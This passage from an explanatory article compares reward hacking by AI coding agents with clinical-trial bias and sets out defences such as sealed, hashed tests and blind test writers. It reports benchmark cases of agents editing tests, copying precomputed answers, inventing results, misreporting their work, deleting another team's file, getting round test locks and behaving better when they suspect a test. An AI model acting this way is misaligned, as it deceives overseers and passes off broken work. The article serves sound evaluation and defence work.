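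The conflicting variant is better protected, because no value can equal both 2 and 3. But one of the two example tasks that Zhong and colleagues print seems to have an honest solution. In that task, an error message should name a missing attribute rather than the property through which the program reached it. The altered suite requires the message to match both names, but the testing tool only searches for each name, so a message that mentioned both would pass, and a human reviewer might well accept it.

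Such cases are very unlikely to explain a rate of 76 per cent. They matter more for very low rates, particularly on the short problems, where nobody checked the alterations against a known solution. GPT-5 had three passes, so one faulty alteration would account for a third of them.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts that an agent might come across while working. The study tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four families of task: building a data pipeline, investigating system logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, which the agent can attempt separately or in a chain where later steps need the output of earlier ones. The instructions do not mention cheating or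 evaluation.

Each attempt goes through two separate checks. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the correct answer, partly on hidden data. Fixed rules are then applied to the log of commands and file access to detect shortcuts. An attempt can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. In one such case, o3 had to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, but it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them.

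On the standard tasks, rates ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent. Thaman also made harder versions, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. A selection of the models shows the pattern:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
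| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose for all 13 models. This overall pattern could not be chance, although the increases for the two Claude models could be if taken alone. In the chained tasks, rates jumped when the chain reached a fifth step, the first step the agent can't check on its own. A developer who sees no cheating on easy tasks therefore can't assume that the same agent won't cheat on hard ones.

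The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training data. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and V3 mainly by having it imitate examples. The gap between 0.6 and 13.9 per cent fits the idea that rewarding results encourages shortcuts. But this is only one pair of models, and their later training also differed in other ways.

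These rates cover all exploits, not just test tampering. The most common exploits were skipping required steps or inventing their results (31 per cent of exploits) and using leaked information (24 per cent). Tampering with the scoring was one of four other categories. The 11.8 per cent rate for o3 here does not contradict its 49 per cent score on ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks, because o3 could not pass those tasks honestly but could pass the ones here.

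The true rates may be higher than the reported ones. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged attempts and found no missed exploits. However, a sample of 50 is too small to rule out exploits in up to about 6 per cent of unflagged attempts. The rules flagged 6.5 per cent of attempts on average, so the true rate could be nearly twice that. The same uncertainty applies to the 0.8 per cent average that Thaman recorded after removing some of the shortcuts and protecting the scoring files.

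### Rates for current models

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat less than their predecessors. The evidence comes from many different evaluations, few of which measure changes to test files separately.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, with a second, easier target planted in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved agent should leave that equipment alone however often it fails at the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3 per cent of attempts, so it had ample opportunity to attack the equipment instead. OpenAI adds that the test covers just two planted services and provides little evidence about other situations.

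A second OpenAI test, which is closer to reinterpretation, measures how often a model misleads the user in its final report on a coding task, for instance by claiming to have checked something it had not. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and warns that the rates will not match those in real use.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about 53 per cent less often than it did for Sol. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore reflect poorer detection. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's violations and 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would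 appear to misbehave half as often even if the two models behaved equally badly. In a clinical trial, this would be differential misclassification by the outcome assessor. The zero in the hacking test doesn't obviously have this weakness, because an attack on the equipment is an action that can be detected without reading the model's reasoning.

*Reward Hacking* follows up ImpossibleBench's question with results for Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, or 20.0 per cent when the instructions discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 and 37.5 per cent, respectively. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has since broadened its alignment testing to cover impossible tasks, and that Opus 5.5 had the best scores to date on its automated behavioural audit. The audit covers thousands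 of simulated scenarios, so a good score is not a measure of test tampering.

Outside testers give more specific numbers. In December 2026 the AI security firm Gray Swan published a reward hacking test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan uses a broad definition that covers both tampering with the scorer and overstepping a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file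 that another team was still using.

The same two Claude models did worse on a different set of tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an unfinished benchmark of planted shortcuts on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. Nearly all of Fable's cheating occurred in two environments. At first peralice suspected that the grader was faulty, because Fable's own account of its work looked honest, but a closer look showed that Fable had misreported numbers in its code in ways that changed what the solution did.

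Opus 5.5 thus has a rate of 4.1 per cent or about 30 per cent, depending on who tested it, and neither figure is necessarily wrong. The ranking of models within one test is more informative than the absolute figures, but it may not hold for other kinds of task.

### What a violation shows about intent

An agent that passes an impossible task has gone against its instructions, but it may not have understood that it was doing so. The instruction to follow the specification conflicts with feedback that a test has failed, and an agent may sincerely conclude that the test takes priority.

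ALEval, a 2026 evaluation, gave six models the 103 short ImpossibleBench problems in their conflicting form, with five attempts at each problem. Whenever a model passed, the program immediately asked it whether it had reward hacked, yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95 problems and GPT-5.4 passed 83, and both answered yes every time. GLM-5.1 answered yes in 77 of 78 cases and gave an evasive answer in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only four problems and Qwen 3.6 Plus only two, and both also answered yes every time. Grok 4.20 passed five and answered no for three of them.

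ALEval interprets this as a sign of confusion about the task rather than deceit. The results are evidence that these models were not hiding what they had done, but they are weaker evidence of confusion, since a model that knowingly breaks a rule can still admit it when asked. The question is also leading. ALEval asked it only of models that had passed an impossible task, so it is unknown how often the same models would "confess" after an honest solution. Denials are ambiguous too, because a model might not consider correcting a seemingly broken test to be reward hacking. Asking whether it had changed the tests would have been clearer.

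*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. ALEval used different tasks and models, so the two results can both be right. Together they show that not all coding agents readily admit to cheating.

In Thaman's study, models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, usually on grounds of efficiency or practicality. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked to train and evaluate a statistical model, inferred that the checking program never opened the model file. It submitted an empty file with invented scores and described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. This is closer to reinterpretation, in which producing an acceptable submission replaces doing the work, than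 to confusion about what the task required.

In one experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. The model had a local program that checked both speed and appearance, but the project notes said that the automatic check before release was temporarily off. If the model could not reach the target, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. In one attempt, it twice reversed changes that spoiled the charts, which suggests that it knew they were unacceptable. Later it noted that the release checks would not detect the damage, reasoned that the instructions never explicitly required the charts to match, and marked the spoiled version as ready.

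This happened in only 2 of 77 attempts. But the researchers also found that the model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability affected whether it took shortcuts. Simple confusion about the instructions would not obviously depend on who was checking.

The causes are probably mixed. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task combined with an overly permissive reading of instructions, which lies somewhere between misunderstanding and deceit. A validator can reject a tampered result without knowing why the agent tampered, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Clearer instructions should help an agent that misunderstood them, though they will do less for one whose behaviour depends on whether it expects anyone to check.

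### Comparing tampering rates with observer bias

The 76 per cent figure for coding agents and the 36 per cent figure for unblinded doctors measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the agents are worse. The first is a tampering rate, the share of attempts in which an agent broke the rules. The second, from the 2012 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, is the average shift in an odds ratio, not the share of patients whom the assessors misjudged.

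No formula converts a tampering rate into a ratio of odds ratios, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose agents A and B each honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks, and each tampers with the tests to pass 12 of the 40 it fails. Both then appear to solve 72. Each agent has tampered on 30 per cent of its failures, and a sixth of its accepted solutions are wrong. But the odds ratio comparing the two agents is 1 with or without the tampering, so the ratio of odds ratios is also 1.

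Now suppose that only agent A tampers, and with just 4 of its 40 failures. The odds ratio for failure should be 1, but the recorded results give

(36 ÷ 64) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 0.84.

The ratio of odds ratios is therefore 0.84. A's tampering rate of 10 per cent is a third of the earlier rate, but it distorts the comparison more. Someone choosing between two agents needs to know about the distortion, while someone deciding whether to accept a piece of code needs to know how likely a pass is to be false.

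Researchers would need a similar design to produce a figure comparable with the one from clinical trials. They would score the same submissions from two agents twice, once with tests the agents could influence and once with tests they could not, and divide one odds ratio by the other. This figure can't be calculated from a benchmark that reports only how often each agent cheated, because it leaves out how many tasks each would have solved honestly.

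The two kinds of study also sample from different situations. The trials with two sets of assessors were real trials with real patients, even if they were not typical ones. ImpossibleBench consists entirely of tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. To get from its rate to a rate in ordinary work, one would need

ordinary rate = p × c + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the share of ordinary tasks whose tests contradict the specification, c is the cheating rate on those tasks and h is the rate on all the others. ImpossibleBench estimates only c. If c is 54 per cent and h is zero, the ordinary rate is about 0.5 per cent when one task in 100 has contradictory tests, and 5.4 per cent when one in ten does. Such tasks do exist outside benchmarks. *The Verification Horizon* found tests built from real projects that demanded a typing error as the correct output. But p will vary from one project to the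 next, and so will c.

Even the cheating rate, c, varies for the same model. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting short problems from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by changing only the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 per cent of Anthropic's impossible problems when it wasn't warned against cheating, but passed only 3.9 per cent of those in ALEval.

OpenAI's simulation is closer to ordinary work because it uses tasks that its employees gave to a coding agent. OpenAI says misbehaviour in the simulation was very rare overall. However, its staff are not typical users, and the company considers the results more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than outside it.

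Some agents now recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so even a deliberately tempting test may understate how often they cheat at work. In one of peralice's environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

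cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. As cheema points out, these percentages do not show whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Tempting tasks raise the measured rate of tampering above the rate in ordinary use, while an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test lowers it, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

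## Fixing the criteria for success before the agent starts

A coding agent that reinterprets its task is doing something close to outcome switching in clinical trials. Before enrolling patients, researchers register a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Outcome switching means replacing it with a different one when publishing the results. A team might register pain at 12 weeks, find no effect, and report pain at 4 weeks as though that had been the plan. Similarly, a coding agent asked to halve a page's loading time might report that it has halved the size of the page's files.

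### Outcome switching and the COMPare project

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting standard that requires authors to declare any change to an outcome. For each of the 67 trials, the team identified the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began, using the protocol if it was public and the trial registry if not, and looked for each one in the published report. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

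The reports correctly presented 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76 per cent) and 55 per cent of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that were not labelled as new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

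Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is true, but researchers should still declare the change. The *New England Journal* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

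Switching outcomes seems to make treatments look better. According to *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 130 of 389 trials changed a primary outcome between registration and publication, and these trials reported effects 16 per cent larger than the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the switching may not explain the whole difference. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, warn that a discrepancy alone does not establish bias. The timing of the change, the reason for it and whether the researchers disclosed it also matter.

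Researchers can edit a trial's plan, so comparing the publication with only the latest version of the plan is not enough. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* traced the registry histories of 292 German trials and found that 161 had changed a primary outcome after the study started. In 41 of these, the publication matched the latest registry entry, and only the older versions showed the change. A developer who compares finished code with only the current specification will likewise miss any edits made to the specification during the work.

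### Why trials fix the analysis before unblinding

Naming an outcome in advance can still leave a lot of room to choose how it is defined. *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* reanalysed the TRIGGER trial using eight definitions of "further bleeding". The definitions differed in whether they included persistent as well as recurrent bleeding, whether they stopped at discharge or at day 28, and whether a doctor's judgement was enough or someone had to see the bleeding directly. The odds ratios ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. Five of the eight were statistically significant.

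Researchers who can see the results can pick the most flattering definition, even without meaning to. If a treatment does nothing and each of eight independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 per cent.

Definitions of the same outcome overlap, so the real figure would be lower than this, but still above 5 per cent. Choosing a statistical method creates the same problem, since there are several defensible ways to handle missing data or decide which patients to include.

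EMEA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2006), the European drug regulator's text of an international guideline, deals with this by limiting what researchers know when they choose an analysis. The main features of the analysis go in the protocol. Statisticians may then refine the detailed plan, for example to decide how to handle extreme values, while looking at data without treatment labels, so they can't tell which choice favours the drug. They must finalise the plan before unblinding, when they learn who received what, and record both dates. Changing a main feature requires a protocol amendment. Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

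Finding out which tests the agent's code fails is the coding equivalent of unblinding a trial. From then on, anyone who edits a test can tell whether the edit will help the agent. But the criteria need to be ready earlier than a trial's analysis plan does, because the agent works towards them and changing them halfway through changes the task.

### Sealing the criteria and logging changes

A project can adapt the trial procedure in four steps.

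1. The project owner writes numbered acceptance criteria. Each one describes behaviour that an outsider could observe, and the list ends with a rule for combining the results, such as "accept the work only if every criterion passes".
2. Someone other than the implementing agent derives tests from the criteria and labels each test with the number of its criterion. Tests for new behaviour should fail on the existing code, since a test that already passes cannot detect whether the agent has added anything.
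3. Before the agent starts, the owner computes a cryptographic hash of the criteria and the tests and stores it with the date.
4. For every later change, the owner logs the old and new wording, the reason, who requested it, who approved it and whether either person had seen the agent's results. The owner then computes a new hash.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Before scoring, a program recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the stored one to check that the file hasn't changed. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas Goldacre and colleagues spent hours on each trial.

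The hash shows only that a file has changed, so the owner needs the log to tell whether the change was legitimate. An agent that can edit both the tests and the stored hash can replace them together. The owner should therefore keep the hash and the log where the agent cannot write to them.

### Rewriting an ambiguous requirement

A seal does nothing for a vague criterion, because an agent can reinterpret it without changing a word. Take a program that imports customer records from a file, with this requirement:

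> The importer should skip duplicate customers.

"Duplicate" might mean the same email address or the same details in every field. The importer might compare each row only with customers who were in the database before the import, or also with earlier rows in the file. "Skip" might mean keeping the old record or replacing it with the new one instead of adding a second. That makes eight readings, as many as there were definitions of bleeding in TRIGGER, and an agent could defend whichever one its code happened to satisfy. A better version would be:

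> Criterion 3. Two records are duplicates if their email addresses match, ignoring case. Records without an email address are never duplicates. The importer compares each row with the existing customers and with earlier rows in the file. When it finds a duplicate, it keeps the earlier record unchanged and does not add the new one. The last line of output gives the number of rows skipped, in the form "skipped: 2". For example, suppose the database contains ana@example.org with phone number 111, and the file contains ANA@example.org with 222, ben@example.org with 333 and Ben@example.org with 444. After the import, the database contains two customers, Ana with 111 and Ben with 333, and the output ends with "skipped: 2".

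The example rules out the other seven readings. If duplicates had to match in every field, the database would have four customers. If the importer ignored earlier rows in the file, there would be three. If it replaced old records, Ana's number would be 222. The criterion also gives the exact form of the output, because an agent cannot be expected to guess the format a test requires. The agent can choose how to find the duplicates, since the owner has no reason to care which method it uses.

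### Who should write the tests

The implementing agent is the easiest test writer to use, but it is also the least independent. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case will fix the function for ordinary lists, write a test with an ordinary list, and see it pass. Asking for more tests may not help, because the agent will probably overlook the same case again.

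A second agent that sees only the specification cannot copy the first agent's mistakes from its code. Themis, an open-source tool for Anthropic's Claude Code, works this way. According to dscherm in *Themis*, a "blind writer" derives tests from the specification and a description of the program's public interface, and the tool blocks it from opening the source code. Themis then seals the tests with a SHA-256 hash before any implementation exists. A third agent, which has not seen the implementer's reasoning, checks the seal, runs the tests and confirms that every criterion has a passing test. If the blind writer can't turn a criterion into a test, it sends the criterion back to a human, which is a useful warning that the wording is too vague.

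dscherm is open about the limits. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, the code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Tests can also be independent and unaltered but too weak to catch a bug. The barriers between the agents are imperfect as well. Themis stops the implementer from changing tests with its ordinary editing tools, but not through the command line, so it relies on the hash to reveal such changes afterwards. In one set of runs, all seven implementing agents attacked the locked tests. Four got past the barrier through the command line, and the hash check caught all four.

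The main trial of Themis used tasks with contradictory criteria, modelled on ImpossibleBench. No agent cheated successfully in 42 runs with the safeguards on. Without them, agents cheated in 2 of 21 runs whose instructions pushed them towards cheating, and in none of 21 ordinary runs. This difference could easily be due to chance. Agents may rarely have tried to cheat on these tasks, so the seven attacks are better evidence that the seal works.

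Tao and colleagues measured how much separately written tests help an agent repair code. One agent read a bug report and the faulty code and wrote a test. A program checked that the test failed on the faulty code, then froze the test. A second agent repaired the code and could revise the repair up to five times using feedback from the frozen test. The researchers scored the final repairs with the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of faults from real projects. Neither agent could see these official tests.

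| Source of the frozen test | Tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair (%) | Faults repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5, untrained | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5, trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 |

The repair agent was the same untrained Qwen model in every row. It did worse with poor tests than with no test, because it changed its code to satisfy wrong or incomplete requirements. When the researchers also trained the repair agent, it repaired 68.3 per cent of faults without a test and 72.6 per cent with tests from the trained test writer.

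These results show that good tests help and bad ones do harm. They are weaker evidence for the value of separating the test writer from the coder, because a separate agent wrote the test in every row that included one. The fairest comparison would be between a separate test writer and an equally capable agent writing tests for its own code, with the same computing budget. The rise from 61.2 to 72.6 per cent does not isolate the effect of separation, because it also reflects training and extra computation.

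Tao and colleagues define two agents as independent if they have separate working histories and editing permissions, but accept that both may misread a bug report in the same way. This seems especially likely when both use the same underlying model. Test-writing skill also varies widely by programming language. The test writer, trained only on Python, produced valid tests for 66.7 per cent of Rust tasks but 2.4 per cent of Java tasks.

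A human who knows why the project needs the change can notice a wrong criterion that an agent working only from the specification would often miss. But writing every test by hand is slow. As a reasonable compromise, a human can write the criteria and a worked example for each, a blind agent can turn them into a full set of tests, and the human can read those tests before sealing them. Even this is too much for minor tasks. dscherm recommends the full Themis procedure only when a false pass would have serious consequences and there is some pressure towards one.

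### Evidence for letting the agent revise its tests

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, argue against freezing tests. In their system, one agent writes tests for a missing function, writes the function, and then revises both for up to ten rounds. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault. The researchers used 455 tasks from eight Python projects to compare this system with a version that froze the tests after the first draft and another that had no tests and reviewed its own code instead.

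| Model | Code review only (%) | Frozen tests (%) | Tests and code revised together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.1 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54.1 | 57.4 | 59.3 |

The percentages come from the projects' existing tests, which the agent could neither see nor run, so it could not have raised its score by weakening its own tests. Revising those tests therefore produced better code. The revised tests were also more likely to accept the correct solution and to catch deliberately introduced bugs.

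Two of the three models did worse with frozen tests than with no tests. This agrees with the ExecCritic results, in which the weakest test writer also lowered the score. An agent's first draft of a test is often wrong, and freezing it forces the agent to write code that accommodates the error.

The study does not support letting an agent revise the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable. Weakening its own tests gained the agent nothing, because the hidden tests decided the score. Most of the remaining failures also passed the agent's own tests and failed only the hidden ones. As Yu and colleagues explain, the tests and code can become consistent with each other while both miss what the project needs. A project can let the agent write and revise as many working tests as it likes, but a separate, sealed set alone should determine the result.

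### Objecting to a faulty test

Sealed tests will sometimes be wrong, and the agent may be the first to notice. If agents can only fail or cheat, some will cheat. It is better to let the agent flag the test and stop, and have someone else decide whether the test is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, in which every task has a test that contradicts the specification, to test whether agents cheat less when they can stop. The agents' instructions already told them to stop at a faulty test, but the program originally made them continue for a fixed number of turns. In the new experiment, an agent could end the task immediately by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, for unclear reasons. Performance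 on the ordinary, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

Instructions alone gave less consistent results. Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on the conflicting short problems, and every prompt prohibited changing the tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Another dropped the demand to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of problems with either prompt. The strictest prompt told the agent to evaluate the tests critically and, if one was flawed, to stop and explain the flaw rather than shape the code to fit it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with the strictest, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent.

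On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. Adding a way to stop then lowered GPT-5's rate to 9 per cent. Newer models may have different rates, but clear instructions and a working stop option are easy to provide.

Stopping was always right on the impossible tasks, but most tests in ordinary work are sound, so false alarms can outnumber valid objections. If one task in 100 has a faulty test and an agent wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the others, a reviewer will get about five mistaken objections for each valid one. The agent should therefore have to name the test and the criterion and explain how they conflict, so that the reviewer can dismiss a weak objection quickly.

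Themis sends each objection to a fresh agent that has seen neither the test writer's reasoning nor the implementer's. This arbiter removes the test if it upholds the objection, keeps the test if it rejects the objection, and passes unclear cases to a human. Ideally, whoever decides also doesn't know whether removing the test would make the agent's work pass, just as statisticians settle the details of an analysis before they learn which patients received the drug.

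Suppose that a sealed test for the customer importer mistakenly expects "skipped: 3" in the example above. A complete log entry might read:

> 14 May, 10:20. Test 3b expected "skipped: 3", but criterion 3 gives 2. The implementing agent raised the discrepancy, and R. Osei, who had not seen the code or any results, decided how to resolve it. The expected value was changed to 2, and the criterion was left unchanged. A new hash was stored, and all submissions were rescored.

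The owner should apply a corrected test to every submission, including those from agents that raised no objection. This matters most when the project is comparing agents. If two agents failed the faulty test but only one objected, rescoring that agent alone would reward it for objecting rather than for writing better code.

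## Keeping the tests and the scoring program out of the agent's control

A stored hash can show that someone changed a test, but it doesn't undo the change or show whether the agent has read something it shouldn't. To prevent both problems, a project has to control write access and read access separately. It has to restrict who can change whatever produces the score, including the tests, the scoring program and the file that holds the result, and who can read what should stay hidden, such as held-out tests, expected outputs or a finished solution. In trials, allocation concealment likewise restricts who can read the list of assignments.

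### Closing one permission at a time

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) varied the two permissions independently. Their agents had to improve programs for three machine learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables of data, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each task, a training script fits a predictive model to one set of examples, and an evaluation script scores it on a separate test set. The agent's workspace held both scripts and all the data, so an agent could inflate its score by editing the evaluation script, or by having the training script read the test data so that the predictive model learned the answers in advance.

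The experiment covered all four combinations of access to the evaluator and the test data. When the evaluator was locked, an agent could still edit the script in its workspace, but the experimenters' program noted the edit and computed the score with an untouched copy kept elsewhere. If access to the test data was denied, any attempt to read it during training failed and was logged.

Atinafu and Cohen ran three kinds of agent under each combination, using two language models. A scripted attacker tried both methods, in 120 episodes per model. A do-nothing control changed no files, also in 120 episodes per model, to show how often the detectors raised false alarms. Two unscripted agents, with instructions only to improve the score, ran 240 episodes per model between them. The rates were the same for both models:

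| Evaluation script | Test data during training | Scripted tampering succeeded (%) | Scripted reading succeeded (%) | Unscripted episodes compromised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | Readable | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Locked | Readable | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Editable | Denied | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Locked | Denied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each defence stopped only one of the two methods. The scripted attacker tried both methods every time, so the results show that the defences work as designed, but not how often a project would need them.

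The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 do-nothing episodes. In 11 of the 240 do-nothing episodes where nothing was off limits, the reported and trusted scores differed without any tampering. Atinafu and Cohen classed these episodes as inconclusive and suggest noise as a cause. However, they do not explain why no mismatches occurred when only the test data was off limits, even though the evaluation script was just as editable.

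The unscripted agents tried to change the evaluation in half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator stopped the edits from affecting any score. It also raised the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the do-nothing control under both locks. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to unscripted agents triggering more evaluations, each with its own extra checks. The slowdown would probably be smaller in a project that scores only the finished work.

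The figure of one half is weak evidence about coding agents in general. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both tiny by current standards. A weak model may edit an evaluation script out of confusion, and the study counted any such edit as an attempt.

The two unscripted agents also ran equal numbers of episodes, and the paper does not give separate results for each. If one agent edited the script every time and the other never did, the rate would be exactly half. If every episode had an independent 50 per cent chance of an edit, the probability of exactly 120 edits in 240 episodes would be about 5 per cent, and the probability of getting that result with both models would be about 0.3 per cent. The published figure may be rounded, so this does not prove that one agent did all the tampering. But if one agent did, adding a third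 that never tampered would have reduced the rate from a half to a third.

The lack of attempts to read the test data is not very reassuring either, partly because the log could miss reads by other programs that the agent started. Stronger agents do look at such files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the reference solution and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a separate folder in the agent's workspace and recorded every access. With the ordinary task instructions, five recent models opened these files in 23 to 48 per cent of runs.

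A notice in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them, so some of this may have been innocent exploration. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. When the instructions prohibited reading the folder, three of the five models never opened the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did in 16 per cent of runs. Instructions therefore help, but keeping the files out of the workspace is more reliable.

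### Read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of test access on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench. By default, agents had full access to the tests. In the read-only condition, the scoring program restored the original tests before running them, and in the hidden condition, agents could not see the tests.

Read-only tests worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but they did not prevent other methods of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, because an agent cannot tailor its code to a contradiction it has not seen. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written unusually permissive code to handle unexpected tests.

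Unlike hidden tests, read-only tests did not lower performance on the solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues recommend using either where feasible. The models they compared are now old, but the problem persists. When Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench, each passed 78 to 100 per cent of the impossible tasks, although the instructions given to these models may have been looser.

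Poor specifications probably cause some of the problems that come with hiding tests. If a test requires an exact name or error message that the specification never mentions, an honest agent needs to see the test to pass it. This is common. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed 731 tasks from a benchmark of real software projects and identified unstated test requirements as the main defect in 141 of them. They repaired most of these by adding the missing detail to the instructions. A project with precise criteria can therefore hide more of its tests without making the work unfairly hard.

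Thaman tested four restrictions on tasks that agents can solve honestly: protecting the scoring files and checking outputs strictly, reducing access to other files, randomising intermediate outputs, and verifying each step. Protecting the scoring alone cut exploits by 41.5 per cent, and reducing file access alone by 36.9 per cent. All four together cut them by 87.7 per cent, from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, probably because the restrictions took away little that an honest agent needed.

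### A trusted runner, step by step

Dan and colleagues also rebuilt their benchmark's scoring program, and their design is a good model for a trusted runner. The procedure below follows that design, with some additions from other projects.

1. Start each attempt in a fresh workspace that contains only what the agent needs. Leave out held-out tests, reference solutions, old builds and any project history from after the task's starting point.
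2. Restrict network access before the agent runs its first command.
3. When the agent finishes, export its changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed. Ignore everything else in the workspace.
4. Create a second clean environment, apply the patch there, and restore the original tests and their supporting files. Add the held-out tests only at this point.
5. Run the tests in the second environment.
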